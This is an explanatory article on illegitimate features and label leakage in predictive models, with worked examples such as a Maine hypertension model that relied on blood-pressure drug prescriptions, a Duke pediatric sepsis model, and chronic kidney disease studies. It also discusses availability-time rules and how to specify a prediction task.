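# Illegitimate features in predictive models: variables that give away the outcome and how to find them before deployment

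## What an illegitimate feature is and why a held-out test does not reveal it

An illegitimate feature is an input that a predictive model should not use for its stated task, either because its value will not exist yet when the model makes its prediction or because it stands in for the outcome. A model with such an input can score very well in development and be nearly worthless in use. The usual test, on records held out from training, often does not reveal the problem.

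Predictive models estimate something unknown from information already on record. Hospitals want to know which patients are likely to die or catch an infection, and universities want to know which students are likely to fail a course. Developers build such a model from old records that already contain the answer. Each input is a feature, such as a patient's age, a blood pressure reading, or the number of clicks on a course website. The outcome, also called the label, is what the model has to predict, as recorded in the data. People who have the outcome are cases, and everyone else is a non-case. Prediction time is when the deployed model must give its answer.

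During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit the outcomes in the old records. Developers do not judge the model on those same records because in the worst case it has memorised them, as the data scientist Claudia Perlich explained on the podcast Data Skeptic. They use a held-out test instead, in which they keep some records back, build the model without them, and then compare its predictions with the outcomes in the records they kept back. Cross-validation repeats this with a different portion kept back each time.

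One of two common performance measures is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, depends more on the top of the ranking. Suppose a hospital acts on everyone above a cut-off score. Precision is the share of those people who are cases, and recall is the share of all cases that the hospital catches. Lowering the cut-off traces a curve of precision against recall, and the AUPRC is the area beneath it. Guessing yields an AUPRC about equal to the frequency of the outcome, so an AUPRC of 0.25 is no better than guessing if one person in four has the condition, but far better if one in two hundred does. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and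 colleagues, 2026), a set of audits for AI agents that build clinical models, uses three collections of hospital records with death rates of about 8%, 2.0% and 0.52%, so it compares AUPRC values only within a collection.

### What "legitimate" means

The general name for this error is leakage. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) draw on two medical prediction contests they had won the year before. They define leakage as predictive information about the outcome that gets into the data through the way people collect, combine or prepare them. In their toy example, a model predicts that people who miss a lot of work are likely to be sick. The correlation is real, but it doesn't help predict who will fall sick, because the days off come after the illness.

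Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich gave the standard formulation of leakage in a 2011 conference paper, which *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) extended. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the outcome that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". To settle what counts as legitimate, they have the modeller define the model's goal explicitly. They also offer a causal reading of leakage, but a legitimate feature need not cause the outcome. Rosset and colleagues had already accepted non-causal associations, as long as the model can properly use them for prediction.

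Nobody can therefore tell whether a feature is legitimate by looking at the feature alone. One of the 2008 contests asked for breast cancer predictions from mammography data, and Rosset and colleagues noticed that patients' ID numbers carried information about who had cancer. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had a malignancy, compared with 1% and 1.7% in the two higher ranges. Rosset and colleagues say that whether the ID number is a legitimate feature depends on how patients got their numbers. If the ranges happen to correspond to regions with more or less cancer, a model for use across those regions may take them into account, though a direct indicator of region would be better. If patients were assigned to a range because they had cancer, as seems to have happened in the contest, the number gives away the outcome.

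Rosset and colleagues also give a time-based rule for predictions about the future. The model sees a set of values *x* at time *t*, and the outcome *y* is settled only later, at *t* + Δ*t*. To avoid leakage, every value of *x* in the training data must have been observed by the corresponding time *t* and not updated since. They say that truly achieving this separation guarantees that there is no leakage, but that it is often hard to do because working databases change constantly and new values may overwrite old ones.

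### Where illegitimate features fit among kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed errors across 17 scientific fields and sorted leakage into three classes: illegitimate features, train-test overlap, and test sets that do not match the population or period the claim is about. In train-test overlap, information from the test records reaches the model during training. This can happen when both sets contain duplicates of the same record, or when developers use all the records to choose features. As an example of a mismatched test set, they cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

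Kapoor and Narayanan divide train-test overlap into four types and mismatched test sets into three, but they do not divide illegitimate features. They reason that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject and varies greatly from one problem to the next, so a general list of subtypes would not help much. Instead, they ask researchers to argue that their features are legitimate. One argument may cover a group of features, but the arguments together must cover every feature, since a single illegitimate one among hundreds can be enough to give away the outcome.

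The terminology in this literature is not settled, and "temporal leakage" can be misleading because its meaning varies. Kapoor and Narayanan use it for a test set that contains data from before the training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, also includes features that use values from after prediction time. A developer can avoid the first problem by testing on a later year and still have many features with the second.

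There is also some doubt about whether an illegitimate feature counts as leakage. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) concedes that one could say the model learned the wrong information and nothing leaked between training and test. It still uses the term because, as with other leakage, developers overestimate how well the model will do on new cases. That seems a sensible reason, but someone who thinks of leakage only as contact between training and test records will check the split, find no problem and stop looking.

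### Unavailable, or available and trivial

A feature can be illegitimate in two ways. The simpler is that its value does not exist at prediction time. Hospitals finalise the diagnostic codes for a stay only after the patient has left. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examines models that use those codes to predict what will happen during the same stay. One of the codes used to predict death in hospital is the code for brain death. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* reports that several variables in a screening dataset had unusually high predictive power. The developers removed eight, including a marker for whether the person had died and the number of days until death or the end of the study. A clinic could not have supplied these before diagnosis, when the model was meant to be used.

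A less obvious kind of illegitimate feature is available at prediction time but makes the prediction trivial. A 2026 review of AI models for chronic kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found many studies that used kidney laboratory values to predict whether a patient had the disease. Doctors use some of those same values to define and stage the disease. A doctor may well have these results in time, but the model will get the right answer by reconstructing the definition. The review says this can be useful for automated classification, but high accuracy at that task is not evidence that the model can detect the disease early.

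An outcome proxy is a feature that reveals the outcome, or reveals that someone already knows about the outcome or is treating it, regardless of the date attached to the value. Some outcome proxies are also unavailable when the prediction is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. The drug information would be missing for a new patient, and there would be nothing left to predict for a patient already on the drugs.

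Not everyone would call the kidney measurements illegitimate. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) argues that it is proper to diagnose an illness by its agreed definition and to use the measurements in that definition as inputs. The problem, according to the paper, is using the same measurements both as inputs and to determine the label. It distinguishes this from leaking features, which it treats as illegitimate in themselves. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if legitimacy depends on the task, as Kaufman and colleagues' approach implies. The same laboratory value can then be a legitimate feature for a program that sorts existing patients and an illegitimate one for a program meant to give early warning.

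The kidney case also falls outside the guarantee that Rosset and colleagues give for their time rule, which assumes that the outcome is still open at time *t*. A patient whose results already meet the definition of kidney disease has the disease at time *t*, so the assumption fails and checking dates alone cannot protect the model. *Model validation in machine learning* counts such stand-ins for the outcome as "label leakage" and advises developers to fix the prediction time, trace where each variable came from and remove those that are unavailable at that time. This is good advice for values that become available later, but it would leave the kidney measurements in the model.

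### The availability rule

For the late values, the test is exact. The availability time of a feature is the moment at which the system that makes the prediction could first read its value. Write *a*(*j*) for the availability time of feature *j* and *t* for prediction time. The feature is usable only if

*a*(*j*) ≤ *t*.

Bao and colleagues build this condition into their audit. They score each feature 1 if its time is no later than the prediction time and 0 if it is later, and a single 0 among the features a model uses counts as a fatal error. A feature's score also depends on the task. Laboratory values from the first day pass when the task is to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. A laboratory result from hour 20 would fail in the tasks that require a prediction at admission. The patient's total length of stay fails in all of these tasks.

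Many features summarise other records, and the condition must then hold for each of those records. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, set this out for models that warn universities about struggling students. If the warning is due on day 14 of a course, the developers must delete every click and submission after day 14 before they count the rest. In a finished course, "total clicks" covers the weeks in which the failing students had stopped logging in, so it partly reveals who failed, even though it looks like a harmless measure of effort. Lê and colleagues add that the date on a record does not always show when all the information in it became available, because a student may hand in an assignment before the cut-off and get the mark after it.

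The rule is a minimum. A feature that breaks it is illegitimate, and a feature that satisfies it may still be an outcome proxy.

### Why a clean split does not help

A held-out test assigns some patients' records to training and others to testing, but both sets have the same columns, so an illegitimate feature appears in both. Developers normally extract their data long after the events, when staff have filled in the codes, results and dates that were missing at prediction time. The model learns to rely on these late values in training, and the test records contain them too. The test therefore correctly estimates the model's accuracy on completed records, but it includes no records as they stand at prediction time, which are what the deployed model will get.

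Rosset and colleagues describe a team at IBM that wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products, using each company's history up to a fixed date. The team then added text from the companies' websites, which helped a great deal, but the websites were available only in their current form. Companies that had bought IBM's Websphere software often mentioned it on their sites, so the word "Websphere" appeared to predict a purchase that had probably already happened. Splitting the companies differently between the training set and the test set would not fix this, because every website in both sets dates from after the purchases. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and acknowledged that subtler traces could remain.

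An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 will develop a disease within a year. The model's only feature is a flag in the record for referral to a specialist clinic, and doctors mostly make that referral after finding the disease. When the developers extract the data after the year is over, 80% of cases and 2% of non-cases have the flag. On the day the model would have had to make its prediction, 4% of future cases and 2% of the others had it.

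| | Completed records | Records at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the flag (of 1,000) | 800 | 40 |
| Non-cases with the flag (of 9,000) | 180 | 180 |
| Share of flagged people who are cases | 82% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| AUPRC | 0.67 | 0.10 |

With one yes-or-no feature, a case outranks a non-case when only the case has the flag. They tie when both have it or both lack it, and the AUROC counts a tie as half. If *p* is the share of cases with the flag and *q* the share of non-cases, the AUROC is *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to (1 + *p* − *q*)/2. For the completed records, that is (1 + 0.80 − 0.02)/2 = 0.89. For the records at prediction time, it is (1 + 0.04 − 0.02)/2 = 0.51, barely better than chance. The AUPRC falls from 0.67 to 0.10, the value expected from guessing when one person in ten is a case.

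Suppose we hold out 3,000 of the 10,000 people at random and train on the other 7,000, so that nobody is in both sets. The held-out set has about 300 cases, of whom about 240 have the flag, and about 2,700 non-cases, of whom about 54 do. These proportions are the same as before, so the held-out AUROC is again about 0.89. Cross-validation would also give about 0.89, and a test set ten times larger would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise.

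Besides scoring worse in use, the model would falsely reassure most of the people who will develop the disease. A model fitted to the completed records estimates an unflagged person's risk at about 2%, because only 200 of the 9,020 unflagged people in those records are cases. At prediction time 9,780 people have no flag, and 960 of them, about 10%, will develop the disease. The model would therefore understate the risk more than fourfold for 96% of future cases.

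If train-test overlap puts the same patients in both sets, a developer can lower the inflated score by removing the duplicates or splitting by patient. These fixes do not work for an illegitimate feature, because the inflation does not come from shared records. Bao and colleagues kept patients strictly apart in their synthetic hospital data, and a simple baseline model still reached an AUPRC of 0.45 with leaking features, compared with 0.27 for the same procedure without them. The inflation was consistently larger in AUPRC than in AUROC, so a team that reports only AUROC may see little sign of a problem.

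Independent organisers and separate test data did not help in the 2008 contests either. The pattern in the patient numbers also held in the test data. In the other contest, contestants had to predict pneumonia in hospital patients, so the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. A pneumonia patient with no other condition was left with an unusually empty record, which gave the diagnosis away. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone would give an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's entry scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88, and it scored the same without the feature they had written to exploit the trace, apparently because their software for building features automatically had found the trace another way. A team that had never noticed the empty records could therefore have produced the same model and believed its score.

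Testing on a later period is a stricter check, but it fails in the same way if the later records are already complete when the developers get them. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that the developers of the high-blood-pressure model had validated it on unseen data from the following year.

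## The hypertension model that used blood-pressure drugs as predictors

A treatment recorded before the outcome can still give it away. The hypertension (high blood pressure) model mentioned above is a well-known example. It predicts who will first be diagnosed with the condition within the next year. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018, *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*) built it from the records of a network that hospitals and clinics in Maine use to share patient data. The network covered almost 95% of the state's population.

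Ye and colleagues used features from one year to predict who would receive a new diagnosis code for essential hypertension, which is hypertension not caused by another disease, the following year. In the first cohort, with features from 2013, 92,512 of 823,627 people (11.2%) received a new diagnosis in 2014. In the second, with features from 2014, 60,065 of 680,810 people (8.8%) received one in 2015. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with a hypertension diagnosis from before the outcome year, so everyone who remained was supposed to be free of the disease at prediction time.

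Ye and colleagues started with 15,280 candidate features and kept the 798 associated with the outcome. They then used XGBoost, which builds decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the trees' scores. The final model used 169 features: 98 prescriptions, 30 diagnoses, 19 measures of how much care a person had used, 14 socioeconomic variables, six laboratory tests, age and sex.

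The model's AUROC was 0.917 in the first cohort and 0.870 in the second. Only the 0.870 is a test result, because Ye and colleagues had trained the model on the first cohort. Earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Ye and colleagues credited the improvement to XGBoost and to predictors that earlier work had ignored. They reported that the model was already running in Maine and hoped it would help doctors prevent or delay hypertension in people at high risk. Three of the researchers were cofounders and part-owners of HBI Solutions, which develops predictive software for health care.

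Some of the 0.870 AUROC reflects age. About 59% of the second cohort were under 35, and few people that young get hypertension, so a randomly chosen case is often much older than a randomly chosen non-case. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.744. The comparison with earlier models is therefore a poor way to judge how much the model gained from better methods or from leakage.

### The letter to the journal

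Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues sent the journal a letter about three months after the paper came out. Ye and colleagues had discussed chronic diseases, mental illness and social conditions as important predictors, but had put the feature ranking in an appendix. Five of the top six features were the popular blood-pressure drugs lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan.

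Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argued that the model might be finding people who already had hypertension but whose records did not yet show it. A doctor who sees one of these drugs on a patient's list can infer hypertension without a model. They granted that this would be good enough for a prediction contest but saw little scientific or clinical interest in it. They asked Ye and colleagues to publish a new AUROC after fixing the problem.

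The journal published the letter in February 2021, nearly three years after receiving it. According to an editorial notice, the original paper's corresponding author did not respond to an invitation to reply. The journal's record for the paper by Ye and colleagues links to the letter but not to any reply or correction, and no corrected score seems to have appeared.

Later sources have nevertheless tended to state the criticism more firmly. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues raised only "the possibility" of the error. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their survey, wrote that such a feature "could lead to leakage". *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, treats the leakage as established and states that the feature inflates the model's performance, but gives no new measurement.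 UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson last updated in 2025, uses the case as a classroom exercise. Datta, Morassi Sasso and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting hypertension onset from longitudinal electronic health records with deep learning*, cite the AUROC of 0.87 as a good result and do not mention the letter.

### How an earlier prescription reveals a later diagnosis

In 2011, a hypothetical patient's doctor finds that her blood pressure is high and prescribes lisinopril. She renews the prescription throughout 2013, but her visits that year are about a bad knee, and nobody enters a code for hypertension. Her doctor enters the code at a check-up in March 2014.

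One patient has had hypertension for three years by 2014, but her record shows no diagnosis before that year, so she stays in the cohort. Her features for 2013 include the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, and in 2014 she counts as a new case. From patients like her, who already have the disease, the model correctly learns that people on lisinopril often get a hypertension diagnosis the following year.

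The availability rule, *a*(*j*) ≤ *t*, does not catch this. The prescription was in the system in 2013, before prediction time, so the feature passes. The outcome's date is misleading because it shows when someone entered a code, possibly long after a doctor found the disease and began to treat it. As in the kidney case, Rosset and colleagues' time rule does not help either, because this patient already had the disease when her record did not yet show it.

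Missing codes are common enough for this to matter. In *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records Through Computable Phenotype Development*, Valvi, McFarlane and colleagues (2023) used a similar network in Indiana and had an experienced nurse read 233 patients' records. The nurse judged that 167 had hypertension during 2014 and 2015, but only 78 of the 167 had a diagnosis code from those years. Codes and raised blood-pressure readings together identified 109. Adding filled prescriptions brought the number to 167, so 58 patients had a drug as their only sign of the three. Many of them may have had normal readings because the drug was working.

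The search for earlier diagnoses in Maine was also short, and seems to have covered only one year for the first cohort, because the data began on January 1, 2013. Griffiths, O'Malley and colleagues (2013), in *Misclassification of incident conditions using claims data*, tested short searches in the insurance claims of older American women. Among women without cancer, they counted 16.9 apparently new cases of hypertension per 1,000 after searching the previous 12 months, and 13.1 after searching the previous 36. More than a fifth of the cases that looked new in the 12-month search had therefore been diagnosed earlier.

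The rate of new cases in Maine also looks high. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026), 9.7% of 13,519 men without hypertension developed it over ten years. In Maine, 11.2% of the first cohort became new cases in one year. The Maine records cover both sexes and only people who had sought care, and the Australian researchers identified cases by drugs dispensed rather than by codes. But the yearly rate in Maine was more than ten times as high, and it seems more likely that many of the Maine cases already had hypertension than that these differences explain the gap.

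The timing of the diagnoses is further, though weak, evidence that some of these patients already had hypertension. Ye and colleagues put 41,329 people in their highest-risk group, and 21,050 of them received the diagnosis within the year, including 8,788 in the first three months. At a constant risk, about 6,700 would have received it in those three months. Existing patients whose hypertension had not yet been coded would produce such an early excess, but so would a group in which some people were at much higher risk than others.

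Ye and colleagues knew that some people with hypertension had no diagnosis code for it, but they listed this as a limitation only because it would make the disease look rarer than it is. In the same study, they used drugs for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia as proxies for those illnesses, because the network had blocked mental-health records for privacy reasons. By the same logic, a prescription for lisinopril can stand in for a missing diagnosis of hypertension.

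### Why testing on a later year did not help

Ye and colleagues built the second cohort the same way as the first. Some people taking blood-pressure drugs in 2014 had no hypertension code by the end of that year but got one in 2015. The pattern the model had learned from the first cohort therefore held in the second, and using it improved the model's test results.

A test on live data might not have exposed the problem either. Unlike values that staff fill in late, the Maine prescriptions were already in the system at prediction time, so the deployed model would have had them. It could have kept scoring about 0.87 as long as it was evaluated against diagnosis codes.

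That score may well be a fair estimate of how accurately the model predicts codes, and Ye and colleagues defined their task as predicting a new diagnosis. But they wanted to use the predictions to prevent hypertension, which is no longer possible for someone already being treated for it. A list of patients who probably have hypertension but no code for it might help a clinic update its records, but that is a much less ambitious use.

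### Other reasons to take the drugs

Kapoor and Narayanan object that the drug information would be missing for a new patient. This is a good objection if a clinic is seeing someone for the first time, but it is weaker for Maine, where the network already held many people's prescriptions. They also object that nothing is left to predict for a patient already on the drugs. This is closer to what seems to have gone wrong, but it assumes that people take the drugs because they have hypertension.

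Many people take blood-pressure drugs for other conditions. Lisinopril and enalapril also treat heart failure, and amlodipine treats angina. *Use of electronic health records to characterize patients with uncontrolled hypertension* gives the example of timolol, which treats hypertension as a tablet and glaucoma as an eye drop. A prescription for angina may also be a legitimate predictor of hypertension that has not yet begun. Ye and colleagues found that people with cardiovascular disease had more than three times the odds of a new hypertension diagnosis.

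The exclusion rule strengthens this counterargument because it removed people who already had a hypertension code. Figures in *Development of a Hypertension Electronic Phenotype for Chronic Disease Surveillance* (Hohman, Zambarano and colleagues, 2023) imply that 112,681 of 130,675 Louisiana patients on blood-pressure drugs had such a code. A rule like the one in Maine would exclude them and leave 17,994 patients, or 14%. People who take the drugs for other reasons would make up a larger share of those remaining patients than of all patients on the drugs.

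In *Performance Scores in General Practice*, Saint-Lary, Boisnault and colleagues (2012) found 1,832 older patients in the records of French general practitioners who were on blood-pressure drugs but had no hypertension code. In 1,088 cases, the patient had another condition that could explain the prescription, such as angina, heart failure or migraine. They presumed that the other 744 had hypertension and that the doctor had forgotten to enter the code.

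By this count, about 60% of the uncoded patients were taking the drugs for another reason. The true share for the drugs at the top of the Maine ranking is probably lower, because a patient with angina can also have hypertension, and because the French list included beta-blockers, which have many other uses and are not among the five drugs in the letter. Even if the French figures applied exactly, two in five of these patients would already have had hypertension.

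### How much of the score is leakage

Nobody can work this out from the published results, but it is possible to say what is missing. Let *s* be the share of recorded new cases who in fact already had hypertension at prediction time. Let *A*₁ be the AUROC for telling these existing patients from the non-cases, and *A*₂ the AUROC for telling the truly new cases from the same non-cases. Because the AUROC is an average over all pairs of a case and a non-case,

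AUROC = *s* *A*₁ + (1 − *s*) *A*₂.

*A*₂ is the number that matters for prevention. If the model ranks existing patients almost perfectly, with *A*₁ = 0.98, and they make up a fifth of the cases, an overall AUROC of 0.870 implies that *A*₂ is about 0.84, still better than the earlier models. If they make up half of the cases, *A*₂ is 0.76, which would be unremarkable. These values of *s* and *A*₁ are invented, and the published results are compatible with either scenario.

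Results from other hypertension models do not narrow this down much. The models in *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reached an AUROC of about 0.77, but they predicted hypertension over ten years rather than one. Datta and colleagues got 0.87 with XGBoost even though they counted a first blood-pressure prescription as a possible onset of the disease, which shows that a high score is possible without the error in the Maine study. However, the cases in their test set averaged 61 years old and the controls 44, and they left out people with only one of three signs of hypertension, so the two groups were easier to tell apart.

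An obvious first step would be an ablation refit, training the same model without the blood-pressure drugs and comparing the scores. The drop in score would be informative, but it would not equal the leakage. It could overstate the leakage because the drugs may also carry legitimate information about heart disease, or understate it if other features, such as the number of visits or the remaining prescriptions, still let the model identify existing patients.

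Separating these effects would require knowing which of the people with a new code in 2015 already had hypertension when the year began. Records from before 2013 would help, as would the reason for each prescription and any blood-pressure readings taken before the first prescription. Some Australian general practices record such details. *Predicted cardiovascular disease risk and prescribing of antihypertensive therapy* counted patients as having hypertension if a doctor had recorded it as a diagnosis or as the reason for a visit or prescription, or if a raised reading came before the drug. For Maine, clinicians could also read the charts of a random sample of the new cases. That would give an estimate of *s*, and the model's scores for the same people would give *A*₁ and *A*₂.

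### Ventilation and intensive care

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues had no access to a corrected hypertension score, but they made a similar comparison using data on COVID-19 patients. They predicted admission to intensive care with and without mechanical ventilation as a feature. Removing that feature lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Precision, the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

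The size of the leak in Maine can't be inferred from this drop, because the two features are illegitimate for different reasons. Hospitals usually ventilate patients only after admitting them to intensive care, so the ventilation value would not exist at prediction time, and a check of when each feature becomes available would remove it. The same check would leave lisinopril in the hypertension model. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, who say that no statistical method can point out leakage, advise researchers to work out how each predictor affects the outcome over time. The order of events in a hospital stay is enough to rule out ventilation, but judging lisinopril requires knowing why the doctor prescribed it.

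## Specify the prediction before looking at features

Mechanical ventilation was an illegitimate feature in the COVID-19 model, but it is legitimate in a model for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse the breathing muscles. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome* describes a model that runs when patients leave hospital and estimates how well they will function a year later, to help staff plan rehabilitation and follow-up. The researchers kept the feature because the hospital knows by discharge who needed a ventilator, and they warned readers that the model is not for use at admission.

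Developers can judge whether a feature is legitimate only against a written description of the prediction task, and they should write it before they see which features score well. Otherwise, a team that finds a highly predictive feature recorded after the prediction time may be tempted to move that time later to keep the feature. The resulting model could be accurate but make its predictions too late to be useful.

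The specification should fix the prediction time, whether the model runs once or repeatedly, who is eligible, what the outcome is and how it gets into the records, and how far ahead the model predicts. It should also name the person who will act on the prediction and state what that person could still change.

### When the model runs

Staff must be able to recognise the prediction time without knowing the outcome. They can recognise "two hours after admission" but not "twelve hours before sepsis begins", because nobody on the ward knows when a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers working with old records can look up when sepsis began, and many have used that to choose their prediction times.

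Lauritsen and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, compared four ways to set up sepsis prediction on the same hospital data. Predicting at a fixed time before onset gave a best AUROC of 0.906. In the other three set-ups, the model ran at regular intervals or when clinical events triggered it, and the best AUROCs were between 0.747 and 0.779. The fixed-time data also gave a poor idea of how many false alarms staff would face, because they had one case for every 15 non-cases, compared with one for every 750 in the simplest version of the regular schedule. Lauritsen and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring model had little or no clinical value.

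Choosing the prediction time based on the outcome can also make the model itself worse. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) trained some models with prediction times that depended on the outcome and others with times fixed independently of it. They tested both on records arranged to resemble real use. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.831 with outcome-dependent times and 0.882 with independent times. For low blood potassium, the figures were 0.740 and 0.829.

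Leakage can be hard to spot when the outcome affects only where a record ends. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common version, in which developers cut the records of cases at the moment of the event but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Time since admission then helps reveal who is a case. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, report that they made this mistake with a model for sepsis in children at Duke University's hospitals. The septic children's truncated records averaged 39.6 hours and the others 77.3, and the model learned to associate short records with sepsis. Its AUROC on past data was about 0.94. In a live trial it ran every 15 minutes, and because every patient's record is short at first, it raised an alarm for almost everyone in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

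If a model runs repeatedly, developers have to apply the availability rule to each run. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes an intensive care model that estimates blood values every hour. For a prediction at hour *t*, the model may use results from those blood tests only from hour *t* − 2 or earlier, because the laboratory may not have returned later results yet. The permitted results include earlier values of the quantity it is estimating. The model may use other kinds of data up to hour *t*.

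### Who is eligible and what counts as the outcome

Eligibility criteria must also use only information available at prediction time. A developer with old records can exclude patients who died on their first day in hospital, but a model that runs at admission can't, because nobody yet knows which patients those will be. For a model that runs repeatedly, the specification should also state when a patient stops being eligible, usually when the outcome occurs.

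The outcome needs a definition based on what staff enter, since the date of an entry may not be the date of the event. Suppose a hospital treats someone after a suicide attempt in March, and a clinician enters the same code again at a follow-up visit in April. A developer who counts codes will see two attempts, and the March code will seem to predict the April one. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* warns that models using codes for earlier attempts may be highly susceptible to this kind of leakage, and proposes a rule for telling new attempts from repeat entries, based on the clinical setting and the time between codes.

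Some outcomes also depend on local habits. A definition of sepsis may require that a doctor ordered a blood culture or started antibiotics, and doctors differ in how readily they do either. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models built on one hospital database, recommends that researchers publish the code that turns records into outcomes. It also recommends repeating the analysis with other definitions, such as one without antibiotics, to check that the model is not just predicting a hospital's habits.

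A model's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. Predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours is a different task from predicting whether they will develop it during their stay, and a feature that helps with one may be useless for the other. Lauritsen and colleagues also allow for a lead time, a gap between the prediction and the start of the period in which the outcome counts. If nurses need two hours to arrange a treatment, a correct warning ten minutes before the event raises the model's score but comes too late for the treatment.

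The lead time therefore depends on who will act on the prediction. Naming that person and their decision also helps expose features that make the prediction pointless. For example, anyone specifying the Maine model would have had to state what a doctor could still prevent in a patient already taking lisinopril.

### Why a ban on future information is too simple

Developers often shorten the availability rule to "no time machine", meaning that a model may use nothing from the future. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that this rule is too simple for clinical models. They define label leakage as the contamination of features with information about the outcome, which can be appropriate or inappropriate. Kaufman and colleagues would not call the appropriate kind leakage, since their definition covers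 only information that the model should not have. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but Davis and colleagues also change the question from whether a feature contains traces of the outcome to whether those traces suit the intended use.

Davis and colleagues decide that by considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. A developer can include an entry for each in the specification. The entry for cadence is the schedule on which the model runs. This schedule mattered for the sepsis model at Duke, which its developers had tested on whole records fed in at once. The live model ran every 15 minutes and had to work with whatever data had accumulated by then.

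A description of the prediction's perspective can state whose view of the patient the model is based on and what that person already knows. Checking dates works least well here. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that subtle leaks can come from information that precedes the outcome, as when a doctor has already started antibiotics for sepsis. The antibiotic order passes the "no time machine" rule, but that doctor learns nothing new from a sepsis warning based on it. The same prediction might be useful to a hospital team that counts infections across all wards and did not write the order.

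A statement of applicability can name the patients and decisions the prediction is meant for. The Guillain-Barré model is for patients about to leave hospital, and its developers ruled out using it on new arrivals. Ventilation is a legitimate feature for patients about to leave, but it would not yet be known for many new arrivals.

These judgements are harder than comparing two dates, and two competent teams could disagree about the antibiotic order. Davis and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off for clinicians and technical staff to weigh together. That seems right, though it means that a team cannot use their framework to certify a feature as safe. The framework can still make the team state the intended use on which it based its judgement.

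### Outcomes defined by their own predictors

Careful timing does not prevent leakage if developers calculate the outcome from the features. *Label leakage unmasked* examines models that screen for autism using short questionnaires. The models received the questionnaire answers as features, and those answers determined the label exactly in the toddler data and approximately in data from a second questionnaire. A model can score almost perfectly on such data by learning the questionnaire's scoring rule. The label was also only a screening result, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could recognise diagnosed autism. When the researchers removed the answers and kept only demographic features, three very different families of model had AUROCs within 0.04 of one another, which suggests that the choice of model then mattered little.

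The same circularity occurs in engineering. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring* is about valves that drain water from steam pipes. With no verified record of faults, the researchers labelled each valve's condition by applying rules to its temperature, sound and cycling signals, then used the same signals as features. For their more advanced models, they removed label-related fields and the variables most likely to encode the rules. They caution that a model may still be able to reconstruct the labels from the remaining signals, so their results measure agreement with the rules, not success at finding broken valves.

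Chronic kidney disease is the best-documented medical case. Doctors diagnose it largely from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, from the kidneys' filtration rate, which they usually estimate from creatinine, and from albumin, a protein, in the urine. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies published between 2021 and 2025. They count a feature as direct leakage if it belongs to the diagnostic criteria, and as temporal leakage if it dates from after the outcome, as dialysis does. Proxy leakage covers features that are largely redundant with a diagnostic marker, such as blood urea. A study's leakage score is

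*L* = 2*D* + *P* + 2*T*,

where *D* and *T* are 1 if direct or temporal leakage is present and 0 otherwise, and *P* runs from 0 to 2. A score of 3 or more counts as high.

Mean accuracy was 95.48% in the 14 high-leakage studies and 80.16% in the five low-leakage studies. Hossain and colleagues attribute this gap of about 15 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 24) to leakage. However, all eight studies that used one small public dataset of 400 patients are in the high-leakage group, so the gap may largely reflect how easy those patients are to classify. One of the five low-leakage studies also used a diagnostic marker, the ratio of albumin to creatinine in urine.

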